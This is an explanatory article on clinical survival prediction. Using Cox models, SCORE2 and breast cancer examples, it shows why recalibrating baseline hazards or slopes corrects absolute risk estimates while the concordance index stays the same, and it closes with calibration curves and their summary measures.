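# Why recalibrating a clinical survival model improves absolute risk estimates but leaves the concordance index unchanged

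## Survival predictions, patient ranking and absolute risk

A clinical survival model predicts the probability that a patient will not have had an event, such as death or a heart attack, by a given time. The prediction is based on covariates, which are patient characteristics such as age, blood pressure or tumour size. Doctors usually quote the absolute risk instead, which is the probability that the patient has the event within a stated time.

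A 50-year-old man smokes. His systolic blood pressure is 140 mmHg, and his total cholesterol is 5.5 mmol/L, of which 1.3 mmol/L is HDL cholesterol. His doctor enters these values into SCORE2, a European model derived from the records of 677,684 people (SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration, 2021, *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*). The model puts his ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death at 5.9% if he lives in a country with low cardiovascular mortality and 14.0% if he lives in one with very high mortality. For a woman of his age with the same risk factors, the estimates are 4.2% and 13.7%.

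SCORE2 predicts a higher risk for the man than for the woman in both groups of countries. Comparing the two of them cannot show whether 5.9% is the right number. Checking that requires following a large group of people with predictions near 5.9% for ten years and counting how many have the event.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match the observed event frequencies. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a simple example of poor calibration in which a model predicts a 70% chance of surviving the next year for each of 100 patients, but only 50 survive. That model might still rank all 100 correctly relative to healthier and sicker patients.

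Statisticians differ on whether poor discrimination or poor calibration matters more. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, call poor discrimination arguably the more important failing, because recalibration (changing how an existing score is converted to a risk) can improve calibration but not discrimination. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, hold that checking calibration in new patients is at least as important as checking discrimination. For example, if doctors offer a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies. The two positions are compatible, because poor calibration can be repairable and still affect patients assessed before the repair.

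### Event times and censoring

Survival models use data that give a time for each patient and what happened at that time. Often, follow-up ends before the event has been seen, such as when the study closes or the patient moves away. This is called censoring, and it means that only a lower limit on the patient's event time is known.

McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes*, built a model on 2,982 women who had breast cancer surgery in Rotterdam and tested it on 686 patients from a German study group. The event was recurrence of the cancer or death. Among the German patients, 285 had the event within five years, and another 280 left observation before five years without one. Counting those 280 as event-free gives a five-year risk of 42%, while leaving them out gives 70%. The standard solution,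 the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each patient for as long as follow-up lasted. At every event time it takes the share of patients still under observation who get through without the event, and it multiplies these shares to estimate the probability of remaining event-free. The risk is one minus that probability, which is 51% at five years for the German cohort.

The method assumes that the patients who leave resemble those who stay. If the sickest patients stop coming to the clinic, the estimate will be too optimistic. Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three kinds of censoring: censoring unrelated to the event time, censoring unrelated to it after accounting for covariates (tumour grade might affect both dropout and death), and censoring that remains related to it even then. Researchers generally cannot tell from the data which of these holds, because they never observe the missing event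 times.

### The Cox model, from covariates to a probability

Most medical researchers who analyse event times use the Cox proportional hazards model. It reaches an absolute risk in a few steps.

The covariates come first. The model multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the prognostic index (PI), and a higher value means higher predicted risk:

$$\text{PI} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

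In the Rotterdam model, a tumour of 21 to 50 mm adds 0.342 to the prognostic index (PI), a larger one adds 0.574, and a grade 3 tumour (the most abnormal-looking cells) adds 0.362. The term for affected lymph nodes is nonlinear and equals zero when there are none. So a woman with a 30 mm grade 3 tumour and no affected nodes has a PI of 0.342 + 0.362 = 0.704.

Next comes the hazard, which is the event rate at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had the event. The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ is this rate over time for a patient whose PI is zero. Everybody else's hazard is a fixed multiple of it:

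$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\text{PI})$$

Since exp(0.704) is about 2.02, the woman in the example has roughly twice the baseline event rate, both in the first month and in the fifth year. The model assumes that this ratio stays constant over time, an assumption called "proportional hazards". Real data often depart slightly from it. McLernon and colleagues found some statistical evidence against it in the Rotterdam data, but judged the departure weak and proceeded with the analysis.

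Adding up the baseline hazard over time gives the baseline survival, the chance that a patient with a PI of zero is still event-free at time $t$:

$$S_0(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h_0(u)\,du\right)$$

For another patient the accumulated hazard inside the exponent is exp(PI) times as large, which amounts to raising $S_0(t)$ to the power exp(PI). Hence the absolute risk:

$$\text{risk by time } t = 1 - S_0(t)^{\exp(\text{PI})}$$

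In Rotterdam the baseline survival at five years was 0.804, so a woman with a PI of zero has a five-year risk of 1 − 0.804 = 19.6%. The table below shows the same calculation for two more women. Its last column uses the Rotterdam weights with an invented baseline survival of 0.90, which a hospital with better treatment might have.

| Woman with no affected nodes | PI | exp(PI) | Risk if $S_0(5)$ = 0.804 | Risk if $S_0(5)$ = 0.90 |
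|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour up to 20 mm, grade 1 or 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| Tumour 21–50 mm, grade 3 | 0.704 | 2.02 | 35.7% | 19.2% |
| Tumour over 50 mm, grade 3 | 0.936 | 2.55 | 42.7% | 23.6% |

The three women are in the same order in both columns because a larger PI always means a larger risk. Baseline survival lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a larger power makes it smaller. The weights alone determine the order, but calculating a probability also requires the baseline. Here, a different baseline cuts every risk by almost half.

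Medical journals have long published the weights of Cox models without the baseline survival. Readers can use the weights to rank patients, but they also need the baseline survival to calculate a patient's absolute risk. The usual way of fitting a Cox model estimates the weights and leaves the baseline hazard unspecified, so researchers have to estimate it in an additional step. Royston and Altman complained in 2013 that authors almost never reported the baseline survival. Nine years later, McLernon and colleagues still found it missing from many papers, partly because statistical software prints it only on request.

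McLernon and colleagues define the baseline at covariate values of zero, while Royston and Altman define it at the average prognostic index (PI). Using a PI with a baseline from the other convention makes every predicted risk wrong but doesn't change the ranking of patients.

SCORE2 uses a Fine–Gray model, a close relative of the Cox model that treats deaths from other causes as competing events. Like the Cox model, it combines weights with a baseline.

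### Counting pairs: the concordance index

The usual measure of discrimination is the concordance index, or C-index. It is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed it in 1982, and Harrell, Lee and Mark (1996) presented it to clinical researchers as an "easily interpretable index".

| Patient | What happened | Predicted five-year risk |
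|---|---|---|
| A | Event at 1 year | 40% |
| B | Event at 2 years | 25% |
| C | Censored at 3 years | 30% |
| D | Event at 4 years | 25% |
| E | Event at 5 years | 10% |

Five patients make ten pairs. A pair is comparable if the patient with the shorter time had the event at that time, because otherwise it is uncertain who had the event first. All four pairs with A qualify. So do B–D and B–E, and B–C qualifies because C was still event-free at three years, which is later than B's event. The pairs C–D and C–E do not qualify, since C may have had the event a month after leaving the study or may never have had it. D–E also qualifies, which makes eight comparable pairs.

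The model correctly orders the four pairs that include A, as well as B–E and D–E. It orders B–C incorrectly, because C had the higher predicted risk but survived longer than B. B and D have the same predicted risk, so their pair gets half credit under the common rule. The C-index is therefore (6 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.81.

A C-index of 1 means that every comparable pair is in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and assigning everyone the same risk also gives 0.5 under the half-credit rule. Below 0.5, the ranking is worse than chance. Most clinical models fall between 0.5 and 1. For example, SCORE2 had C-indices from 0.67 to 0.81 in the 25 cohorts used for its external validation (testing on patients whose data were not used to build the model).

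Rules for ties vary. If B–D earned no credit but stayed among the comparable pairs, the example would give 0.75, and dropping the pair would give 0.86. For tied times, most programs count a pair as comparable if one patient had the event and the other was censored, and leave it out if both had the event. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, compared the available R and Python packages and found that programs that nominally compute the same index can return different values. One of them, pysurvival, reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a model that ranks patients backwards appears to rank them well.

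Another weakness of Harrell's count is that the set of comparable pairs depends on who dropped out of the study. Late events are under-represented because many patients who would have had one had already left. Uno's version of the C-index corrects for this by weighting each pair by $1/\hat{G}(t)^2$, where $t$ is the time of the earlier event and $\hat{G}(t)$ is the estimated probability of still being uncensored then. A pair counts four times if that probability is one half and a hundred times if it is one tenth, so a handful of pairs can dominate the result when the probability is low. For that reason, Uno's version ignores pairs whose earlier event comes after a chosen cut-off time. In simulations by Sierra and colleagues, this kind of weighting brought the estimates closer to the true value on average but made them more scattered.

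Uno's correction for censoring matters most when many patients are censored. In Rotterdam, where only 126 of 2,982 women were censored before five years, McLernon and colleagues got a concordance index of 0.682 with both Harrell's version and Uno's. In the German cohort, they got 0.652 with Harrell's and 0.634 with Uno's.

Antolini's version of the C-index is meant for models without proportional hazards, whose predicted survival curves can cross. One patient may then have a higher risk than another at two years but a lower risk at eight, so no single ranking holds at all times. For each comparable pair, the index checks whether the patient who had the earlier event had the lower predicted survival at the time of that event. This can change the result a lot for some models, but it changes little for a Cox model, which ranks patients in the same order at every time. On data from 1,937 breast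 cancer patients, Sierra and colleagues found that a neural network called DeepHit ranked first of five models by Antolini's index (0.660) but last by a censoring-weighted index of Uno's type (0.591). The Cox model scored between 0.63 and 0.64 on both.

All three versions work only with comparisons of the form "higher or lower". Lillelund and colleagues accordingly list none of them as sensitive to miscalibration. They also surveyed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025, a sample that leans towards machine learning. Harrell's C-index appeared in 62 of them, while the most common dedicated test of calibration appeared in nine. (The Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination and comes up later, was more popular than that.)

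### Why a model meets a different event rate elsewhere

A model can predict average risk accurately in a cohort with a different event rate if its covariates account for the difference. About 43% of the Rotterdam women had a recurrence or died within five years, against 51% in the German cohort. But the German patients had more affected lymph nodes (a median of three, against one in Rotterdam), which the model includes as a covariate. With the weights and baseline from Rotterdam, the average predicted risk for the German patients was 50%, close to the observed 51%.

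Absolute risk estimates can be wrong when populations differ in something that is not among the covariates. Treatment, diet, other illnesses and access to care all affect how often events happen, and in a Cox model the effects that the covariates miss become part of the baseline hazard. That baseline therefore reflects the place and the years in which the researchers collected their data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* makes this point about differences between hospitals and regions, and cites a coronary heart disease model by Wilson and colleagues that overestimates risk by very different amounts in different settings.

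EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. Predictions rose because patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. One suggestion is that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The C-index (in its form for yes-or-no outcomes, which needs no event times) varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the growing overestimation of risk.

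The way predictors are measured can differ, as well as the patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians, and the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A weight estimated under one definition does not mean the same thing under another, so the mismatch can make the ranking of patients less accurate as well as the predicted probabilities.

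Differences in event rates have been a recurring problem in European heart medicine for decades. The American Framingham score overestimated risk in some European populations, which was the main reason for developing the original SCORE model, according to the review *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*. SCORE itself was based on data from people recruited before 1986. SCORE2 adapts its predictions to four groups of countries, from those with fewer than 100 cardiovascular deaths a year per 100,000 people to those with 300 or more, which is why the smoker at the beginning has two such different risks. *Beyond SCORE2*, a review written with Romania in mind, accepts that the adjustment is necessary but objects that it makes a patient's predicted risk depend on their country as well as their body, when countries are not internally uniform.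 This is a fair objection to reading 14.0% as a fact about one man, but a weaker one to using it as an average, which would be badly wrong without the adjustment.

The C-index also changes from one population to another, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the weights. When patients are similar, their predicted risks are close together, so the patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median C-index fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for the greater similarity of the new patients raised it to 0.68, so that similarity accounted for about a third of the fall. Comparing C-indices from different cohorts therefore cannot isolate the effect of recalibration. That requires scoring the same patients before and after the model is recalibrated.

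## Why recalibration keeps patients in the same order

Halving every predicted risk in the five-patient table above leaves the C-index at 0.81. Patient A still has the highest risk, C still comes second, and B and D are still tied. The C-index stays the same whenever a single strictly increasing function converts every patient's old risk into a new one. A function is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output.

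### The proof

Let $t_i$ be the observed time of patient $i$, let $\delta_i$ be 1 if that time ended with the event and 0 if it ended with censoring, and let $r_i$ be the predicted risk. The C-index is then a ratio of two sums over pairs of patients, as in *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024). With half credit for ties and an optional weight $w_i$, it becomes

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i\,\delta_i\,\mathbb{1}[t_i < t_j]\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = r_j]\right)}{\sum_{i,j} w_i\,\delta_i\,\mathbb{1}[t_i < t_j]}$$

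The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the factor $\delta_i\,\mathbb{1}[t_i < t_j]$ selects the comparable pairs. Harrell's version sets every weight to 1. Uno's weights depend on when patients were censored, not on their predicted risks. The predicted risks appear only in the large parentheses in the numerator, and only in comparisons between two patients.

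If we replace each risk $r_i$ with $g(r_i)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(r_i) > g(r_j)$ whenever $r_i > r_j$, and equal risks stay equal. Every pair therefore gets the same credit as before, so the numerator of $C$ is unchanged. The denominator doesn't depend on the risks, so $C$ is unchanged too. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, prove this as a lemma in two lines.

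This kind of recalibration keeps tied patients tied and creates no new ties, so the C-index stays the same however ties are scored. The software packages that Sierra and colleagues compared may give different C-indexes for the same model, but each should return the same value before and after recalibration, apart from rounding errors.

Antolini's version of the concordance index compares two patients' predictions at a single time. The recalibration function can therefore differ from one time to another without changing the index, as long as at each time it is strictly increasing and the same for all patients.

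The argument also applies to models that predict event times. Lillelund and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks patients perfectly even though every predicted time is twice as long as the true one.

Da Silva and Alvares (2026) write in *The C-index illusion* that discrimination is unaffected by "any monotonic transformation of the predicted risk". This is slightly too broad, because a decreasing function is also monotonic and reverses the ranking. Monotonic functions, as usually defined, can also have flat stretches, which create ties.

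### The recalibration formulas

The most common recalibration methods use functions that are strictly increasing under conditions that are usually easy to check. Below, $p$ is a patient's original predicted risk by a fixed time, and $p'$ is the recalibrated risk.

**Scaling the baseline hazard.** The smallest change is to multiply the baseline hazard by a constant $k$ greater than zero. This multiplies everyone's accumulated hazard by $k$ and raises everyone's survival probability to the power $k$:

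$$p' = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Patients with a higher risk before recalibration have lower survival probabilities, and raising every probability to the same positive power keeps them in the same order. In *Individual participant data meta-analysis for external validation, recalibration, and updating*, Ensor, Snell and colleagues apply this method to a model in which the logarithm of the accumulated hazard is a smooth curve over time plus the prognostic index. They re-estimate only the curve's constant term. Adding $c$ to that term multiplies every patient's hazard by $e^c$, so their order cannot change.

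**Re-estimating the whole baseline.** A constant factor is not enough if events in the new population also come earlier or later than the model expects. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* sets out the procedure for a Cox model. Researchers calculate each new patient's prognostic index with the original weights. They then fit a Cox model with that index as the only covariate and its coefficient fixed at 1, and estimate a new cumulative baseline hazard $\hat{H}_{\text{new}}(t)$ from the new patients' data. The updated risk is

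$$p' = 1 - \exp\left(-\hat{H}_{\text{new}}(t)\,\exp(\text{PI})\right)$$

At any one time, replacing the baseline hazard multiplies every patient's cumulative hazard by the same factor $k$, the new cumulative baseline hazard divided by the old one. This factor can vary over time, but it is the same for all patients at each time. As *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* notes, discrimination does not change.

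The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a model for people with kidney disease, shows why the factor may need to vary with the time horizon. *The kidney failure risk equation predicts kidney failure* tested the model in Tasmania and re-estimated its baseline survival from local data. The two-year value rose from 0.9832 to 0.9890 and the five-year value from 0.9365 to 0.9633. Dividing the logarithm of each new value by that of the old one gives a factor of 0.65 at two years and 0.57 at five, so one constant could not have matched both. For a patient with five times the baseline hazard, the predicted five-year risk would fall from 28.0% to 17.1%, but the patient would still rank above everyone with a lower prognostic index.

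**Multiplying the prognostic index by a slope.** The first two methods leave the gaps between patients' prognostic indices as they were. A model may also exaggerate or understate those gaps. The remedy is to multiply every prognostic index by the same number $b$ and usually to re-estimate the baseline too:

$$p' = 1 - \exp\left(-\hat{H}_{\text{new}}(t)\,\exp(b \times \text{PI})\right)$$

The number comes from the calibration slope, which is the coefficient of the prognostic index when researchers refit it in new patients. A slope of 1 means that the spread of predictions is about right. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close together, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model with overly extreme predictions, which gives a risk near 100% to patients of whom 75% have the event, and near 0% to patients of whom 25% have it.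 Ensor and colleagues give overfitting as a typical reason for a slope below 1. An overfitted model's weights are too large because they partly reflect chance patterns in the original data.

If a hospital found a slope of 0.8 for the Rotterdam breast cancer model and kept the original baseline, the prognostic indices of the three women in the earlier table would become 0, 0.563 and 0.749. Their five-year risks would change from 19.6%, 35.7% and 42.7% to 19.6%, 31.8% and 37.0%, which are closer together but in the same order.

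In a Cox model, the slope is the value of $b$ that maximises the partial log-likelihood:

$$\ell(b) = \sum_{i:\,\delta_i = 1}\left[\,b\,\text{PI}_i - \ln \sum_{j \in R_i} \exp(b\,\text{PI}_j)\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is the set of patients still under observation just before patient $i$'s event, including patient $i$. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that patient $i$ had the event, given that one patient in $R_i$ had it at that moment. Unlike the C-index, this quantity depends on how far apart the prognostic indices are. Chen and colleagues show that it curves downwards everywhere if the indices vary among the patients at risk, so it has at most one peak. If the model orders the patients perfectly, there is no peak, because a larger $b$ always fits better.

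Chen and colleagues also tried a wide range of multipliers on 800 simulated patients. The C-index stayed the same to five decimal places, while the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) ranged from about 5.7 to about 14.2 and was lowest at an intermediate multiplier. They were studying how neural networks learn, and they warn that a network's likelihood can keep improving after its ranking has stopped improving. For the same reason, correcting the slope of a model already in use can improve its fit to new patients without changing the C-index.

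**Logistic recalibration.** This method works with the log-odds of having the event by a fixed time, $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, and fits a straight line to them:

$$\text{logit}\,p' = a + b\,\text{logit}\,p, \qquad b > 0$$

Patients with higher predicted risks have higher log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds by a positive $b$, adding $a$, and converting the results back to probabilities keeps the patients in the same order. Because the method treats the outcome as yes or no, researchers have to adjust for patients censored before the fixed time.

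Recalibration can change the intercept $a$ alone or both $a$ and the slope $b$. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* examines predictions of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The original model greatly underestimated the risk. Its average error on the log-odds scale was 1.805, so its predicted odds were about six times too low. Re-estimating $a$ reduced the error to −0.045, and re-estimating $b$ then corrected a remaining problem with the slope. Discrimination stayed the same after the first step and did not improve after the second.

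Computer scientists call a close relative of this method Platt scaling or sigmoid calibration. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the Python package scikit-learn, gives the formula as $1/(1 + \exp(A f + B))$, where $f$ is the model's output, and recommends the method to users who want to keep the ranking. The exponent lacks the usual minus sign, so the function increases with $f$ only if the fitted $A$ is negative, as it normally is when higher outputs go with more events.

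All four methods can be written as functions of the old risk at a fixed time:

| Method | New risk $p'$ from old risk $p$ | Order is unchanged if |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the baseline hazard | $1-(1-p)^k$ | $k > 0$ |
| Re-estimate the whole baseline | $1-(1-p)^{k(t)}$ | $k(t) > 0$ |
| Multiply the prognostic index by a slope | $\ln(-\ln(1-p')) = a + b\,\ln(-\ln(1-p))$ | $b > 0$ |
| Logistic recalibration | $\text{logit}\,p' = a + b\,\text{logit}\,p$ | $b > 0$ |

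In the third row, $a$ is the log of the new cumulative baseline hazard minus $b$ times the log of the old one. Scaling the baseline is the special case where $b$ is 1.

Ensor and colleagues applied three recalibration methods, of the kinds in the first three rows of the table, to a breast cancer model in seven cohorts. The pooled C-index was 0.667 before recalibration and after each method, with the same confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.699. Because the proof allows no other result, this is mainly a check on the calculations.

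### A worked example with 300 patients

In one example, three groups of 100 patients are all followed for ten years with no censoring. The model overestimates risk in every group, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9.

| Group | Predicted risk | Patients with the event | Predicted survival | Its square root | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 19% | 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Middle risk | 36% | 20 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 20% |
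| High risk | 64% | 40 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 40% |

Setting $k$ to one half halves the cumulative baseline hazard and replaces each survival probability with its square root. The new risks match the observed frequencies exactly. Halving the risks themselves would have given 9.5%, 18% and 32%, which do not match.

Pairing each of the 70 patients who had the event with each of the 230 who did not gives 70 × 230 = 16,100 pairs for measuring the ranking.

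| Group of the patient with the event | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Middle risk | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| High risk | 6,800 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Total | 8,600 | 4,900 | 2,600 |

For example, each of the 40 high-risk patients with the event forms a correctly ordered pair with the 90 low-risk and 80 middle-risk patients without it, which makes 40 × 170 = 6,800. With half credit for ties, the ten-year concordance is

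$$\frac{8{,}600 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4{,}900}{16{,}100} = 0.686$$

Recalibration doesn't change which pairs are concordant, discordant or tied, so the concordance index stays at 0.686. It is also unchanged if ties get no credit (0.534) or are left out (0.768). The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, improves from 0.194 to 0.163.

This count measures discrimination at a fixed time. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* distinguishes this from discrimination over the whole follow-up, which Harrell's C-index measures. Harrell's C-index would also compare the 70 patients with events with one another, adding as many as 2,415 pairs. The table has no event times, so we can't calculate the full C-index, but recalibration would leave the patients in those pairs in the same order too.

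Logistic recalibration gives nearly the same probabilities. Its fitted parameters for these 300 patients are $a \approx -0.90$ and $b \approx 0.88$, and its three risks are within 0.4 percentage points of the observed frequencies. The concordance is again 0.686.

An unchanged C-index is no evidence that a recalibration was done well, because a harmful adjustment would also leave it unchanged. If someone mistakenly doubled the cumulative hazard instead of halving it, the predicted risks would rise to 34%, 59% and 87%, but the C-index would still be 0.686.

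### When the order can change

The proof assumes that researchers score the same patients before and after recalibration and apply the same function to every patient's risk. If they use separate functions for two regions, for example, the risk order of patients from different regions can change.

Software can break the second condition without the user noticing. By default, scikit-learn's calibration tool trains several copies of the model on different parts of the data, fits a separate calibration function to each copy and averages the results. The average is not a function of the original model's risk, so the patients' order can change even if every calibration function is strictly increasing. The tool's option to calibrate a single, already trained model avoids this.

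When a model's predicted survival curves cross, recalibration can change Harrell's C-index if the program calculates it by first summarising each curve in one number. Suppose that number is the sum of the predicted survival at one and two years. One patient has 60% and 50%, which add up to 1.1, and another has 90% and 30%, which add up to 1.2, so the first patient ranks as higher risk. If recalibration changes the one-year values to 80% and 90% and leaves the two-year values alone, the sums become 1.3 and 1.2, and the ranking flips. The order at each separate time has not changed, so Antolini's index stays the same. This cannot happen in a Cox model, because proportional hazards give patients the same ranking at all times, as Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Cox Models*.

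#### Negative slopes

A negative slope reverses the order of the patients. In the worked example, the 8,600 correctly ordered pairs would become incorrect, the 2,600 incorrectly ordered pairs would become correct, and tied pairs would stay tied. Concordance would fall from 0.686 to 0.314, which is 1 − 0.686. A perfect model would go from 1 to 0, the value that *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (2022) gives for a model that puts every pair in the wrong order. A slope of exactly zero gives everyone the same risk and a concordance of 0.5.

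A fitted slope below zero means that patients with higher predicted risks tended to have the event later, or not at all. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because of a coding error, such as entering survival probabilities where the program expects risks. Applying the negative slope would raise the C-index, but it is sensible to find the cause first.

#### Flat steps in isotonic regression

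Isotonic regression is a more flexible form of recalibration. It doesn't assume a formula such as a straight line on the log-odds scale. It sorts patients by predicted risk and looks for the new risks that are closest to the outcomes, under the single rule that they must never go down as the old risk goes up:

$$\min_{p'_1,\dots,p'_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p'_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p'_1 \le p'_2 \le \dots \le p'_n$$

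Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the event by the fixed time and 0 otherwise. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) points out that the rule uses ≤ rather than <. Wherever a group with a lower predicted risk has a higher event frequency than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average event frequency. The resulting step function never reverses the order of two patients, but patients on the same step become tied.

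Each new tie changes a pair's credit from 1 or 0 to one half, so the C-index can move by at most half the share of pairs that become tied. Berta and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent measure never falls in the patients used to fit the staircase. The algorithm merges groups only if their event frequencies are in the wrong order, so each merger turns at least as many wrongly ordered pairs as correctly ordered ones into ties.

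That guarantee does not extend to new patients. Suppose a hospital fits isotonic regression to a separate sample of 300 patients in the same three groups. By chance, 16 low-risk patients and only 12 middle-risk patients have the event, along with 40 high-risk patients. The algorithm merges the two lower groups and assigns them all a risk of 14%, which raises the concordance in that sample from 0.652 to 0.665. When the hospital applies the same staircase to the 300 patients of the worked example, their concordance falls from 0.686 to 0.655, because the two lower groups did differ in risk. With only three groups, one merger affects many pairs. A staircase with many small steps would usually have a smaller effect.

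Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Isotonic Survival Regression*, extend the method to whole survival curves with censoring. They require that predicted survival never rise with time or with the model's risk score, and they list the method as preserving the C-index. This is exactly true if the C-index is computed from the original risk score, which the method does not change. If it is computed from the recalibrated probabilities, new ties can change it slightly. Rounding has a similar effect, since risks of 2.6% and 3.4% both become 3%. Ranking patients by the original score and using the new probabilities only as absolute risks avoids both problems.

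## How recalibration changes the calibration curve and the Brier score

A calibration curve plots the observed event frequency by a fixed time against the predicted risk. For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve is a diagonal line where the two are equal. In the example with 300 patients, the original model gives three points: observed frequencies of 10%, 20%, and 40% at predicted risks of 19%, 36%, and 64%, respectively. All three lie below the diagonal because the model overestimates risk.

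Recalibration changes the predicted risks but not the observed outcomes, so each point on the calibration curve moves horizontally. Halving the cumulative hazard moves the three points left by 9, 16 and 24 percentage points, onto the diagonal.

### Drawing the curve when some patients are censored

When some patients are censored before the chosen time, researchers can't directly count how many had the event by then. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren, 2020) describes the usual solution. Researchers sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups (often ten of equal size) and estimate the risk in each group with the Kaplan–Meier method. They plot each group as one point, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and its Kaplan–Meier risk on the vertical axis.

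The boundaries between groups are arbitrary, and grouping loses precision. For example, if predictions in the top group range from 50% to 90%, they could be too low at one end and too high at the other while the group's point still falls on the diagonal.

A smooth calibration curve can be drawn without grouping patients. Austin and colleagues convert each predicted risk $p$ to $\ln(-\ln(1-p))$ and fit a second Cox model to the new patients with this value as the only covariate. They model its effect with a spline, a curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, so the relationship can bend. The height of the calibration curve at $p$ is the second model's risk for a patient with prediction $p$. If the spline were a straight line, this would be the slope recalibration of the previous section.

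The spline method assumes proportional hazards. Austin and colleagues compared it with hazard regression, a more flexible method that does not. In their simulations, the two methods gave almost the same calibration curves when the original model had the right form. When it left out a squared term or an interaction, hazard regression tended to come closer to the true curve.

*Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* uses pseudo-values instead, which need neither groups nor a second Cox model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the Kaplan–Meier risk for all $n$ patients and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the same estimate without patient $i$. The pseudo-value for that patient is

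$$\hat\theta_i = n\hat\theta - (n-1)\hat\theta_{-i}$$

For patients A to E in the earlier table, the Kaplan–Meier risk at four and a half years is 70%. Without C, who was censored at three years, it is 75%. C's pseudo-value is therefore 5 × 0.70 − 4 × 0.75 = 0.5. This matches what happened to the two patients still under observation after C left, since one had the event by four and a half years and the other did not. The pseudo-values for A, B, D and E are 1, 1, 1.5 and −0.5. The last two are impossible as probabilities, but the five pseudo-values average 0.7, the same as the Kaplan–Meier risk, and smoothing them against the predicted risks gives a calibration curve.

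### What a baseline shift and a slope change do to the curve

Scaling the baseline hazard moves every point to the left if the factor is below 1 and to the right if it is above 1. Points near 0% or 100% hardly move. Scaling works well when the whole curve lies on one side of the diagonal, as in the example.

If a model's predictions are too extreme, its calibration curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. For example, a model might predict risks of 5%, 20% and 60% for three equal groups in which 10%, 20% and 36% have the event, so its curve crosses the diagonal at 20%. Halving the cumulative hazard would change the predictions to 2.5%, 10.6% and 36.8%, which improves the prediction for the high-risk group but worsens the other two. Multiplying the prognostic index by a slope of 0.5, and choosing the baseline to keep the middle prediction at 20%, gives 10.1%, 20.0% and 36.4%. This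 moves the low-risk point right and the high-risk point left, almost onto the diagonal.

Some calibration curves bend in ways that neither correction can fix. Replacing each predicted risk with the height of the curve at that point is more flexible, but if a smooth curve dips anywhere, the replacement changes the order of patients. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) draws the curve for yes-or-no outcomes by isotonic regression, which cannot dip. Isotonic regression also groups the patients automatically, so two researchers with the same data get the same diagram.

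### Summarising the curve in a number

Mean calibration compares the observed risk in the whole cohort with the average predicted risk, usually as a ratio whose ideal value is 1. In the 300-patient example, the ratio is 23.3% / 39.7% = 0.59 before recalibration and 1 afterwards. For the Rotterdam breast cancer model in German patients, McLernon and colleagues report a ratio of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.14).

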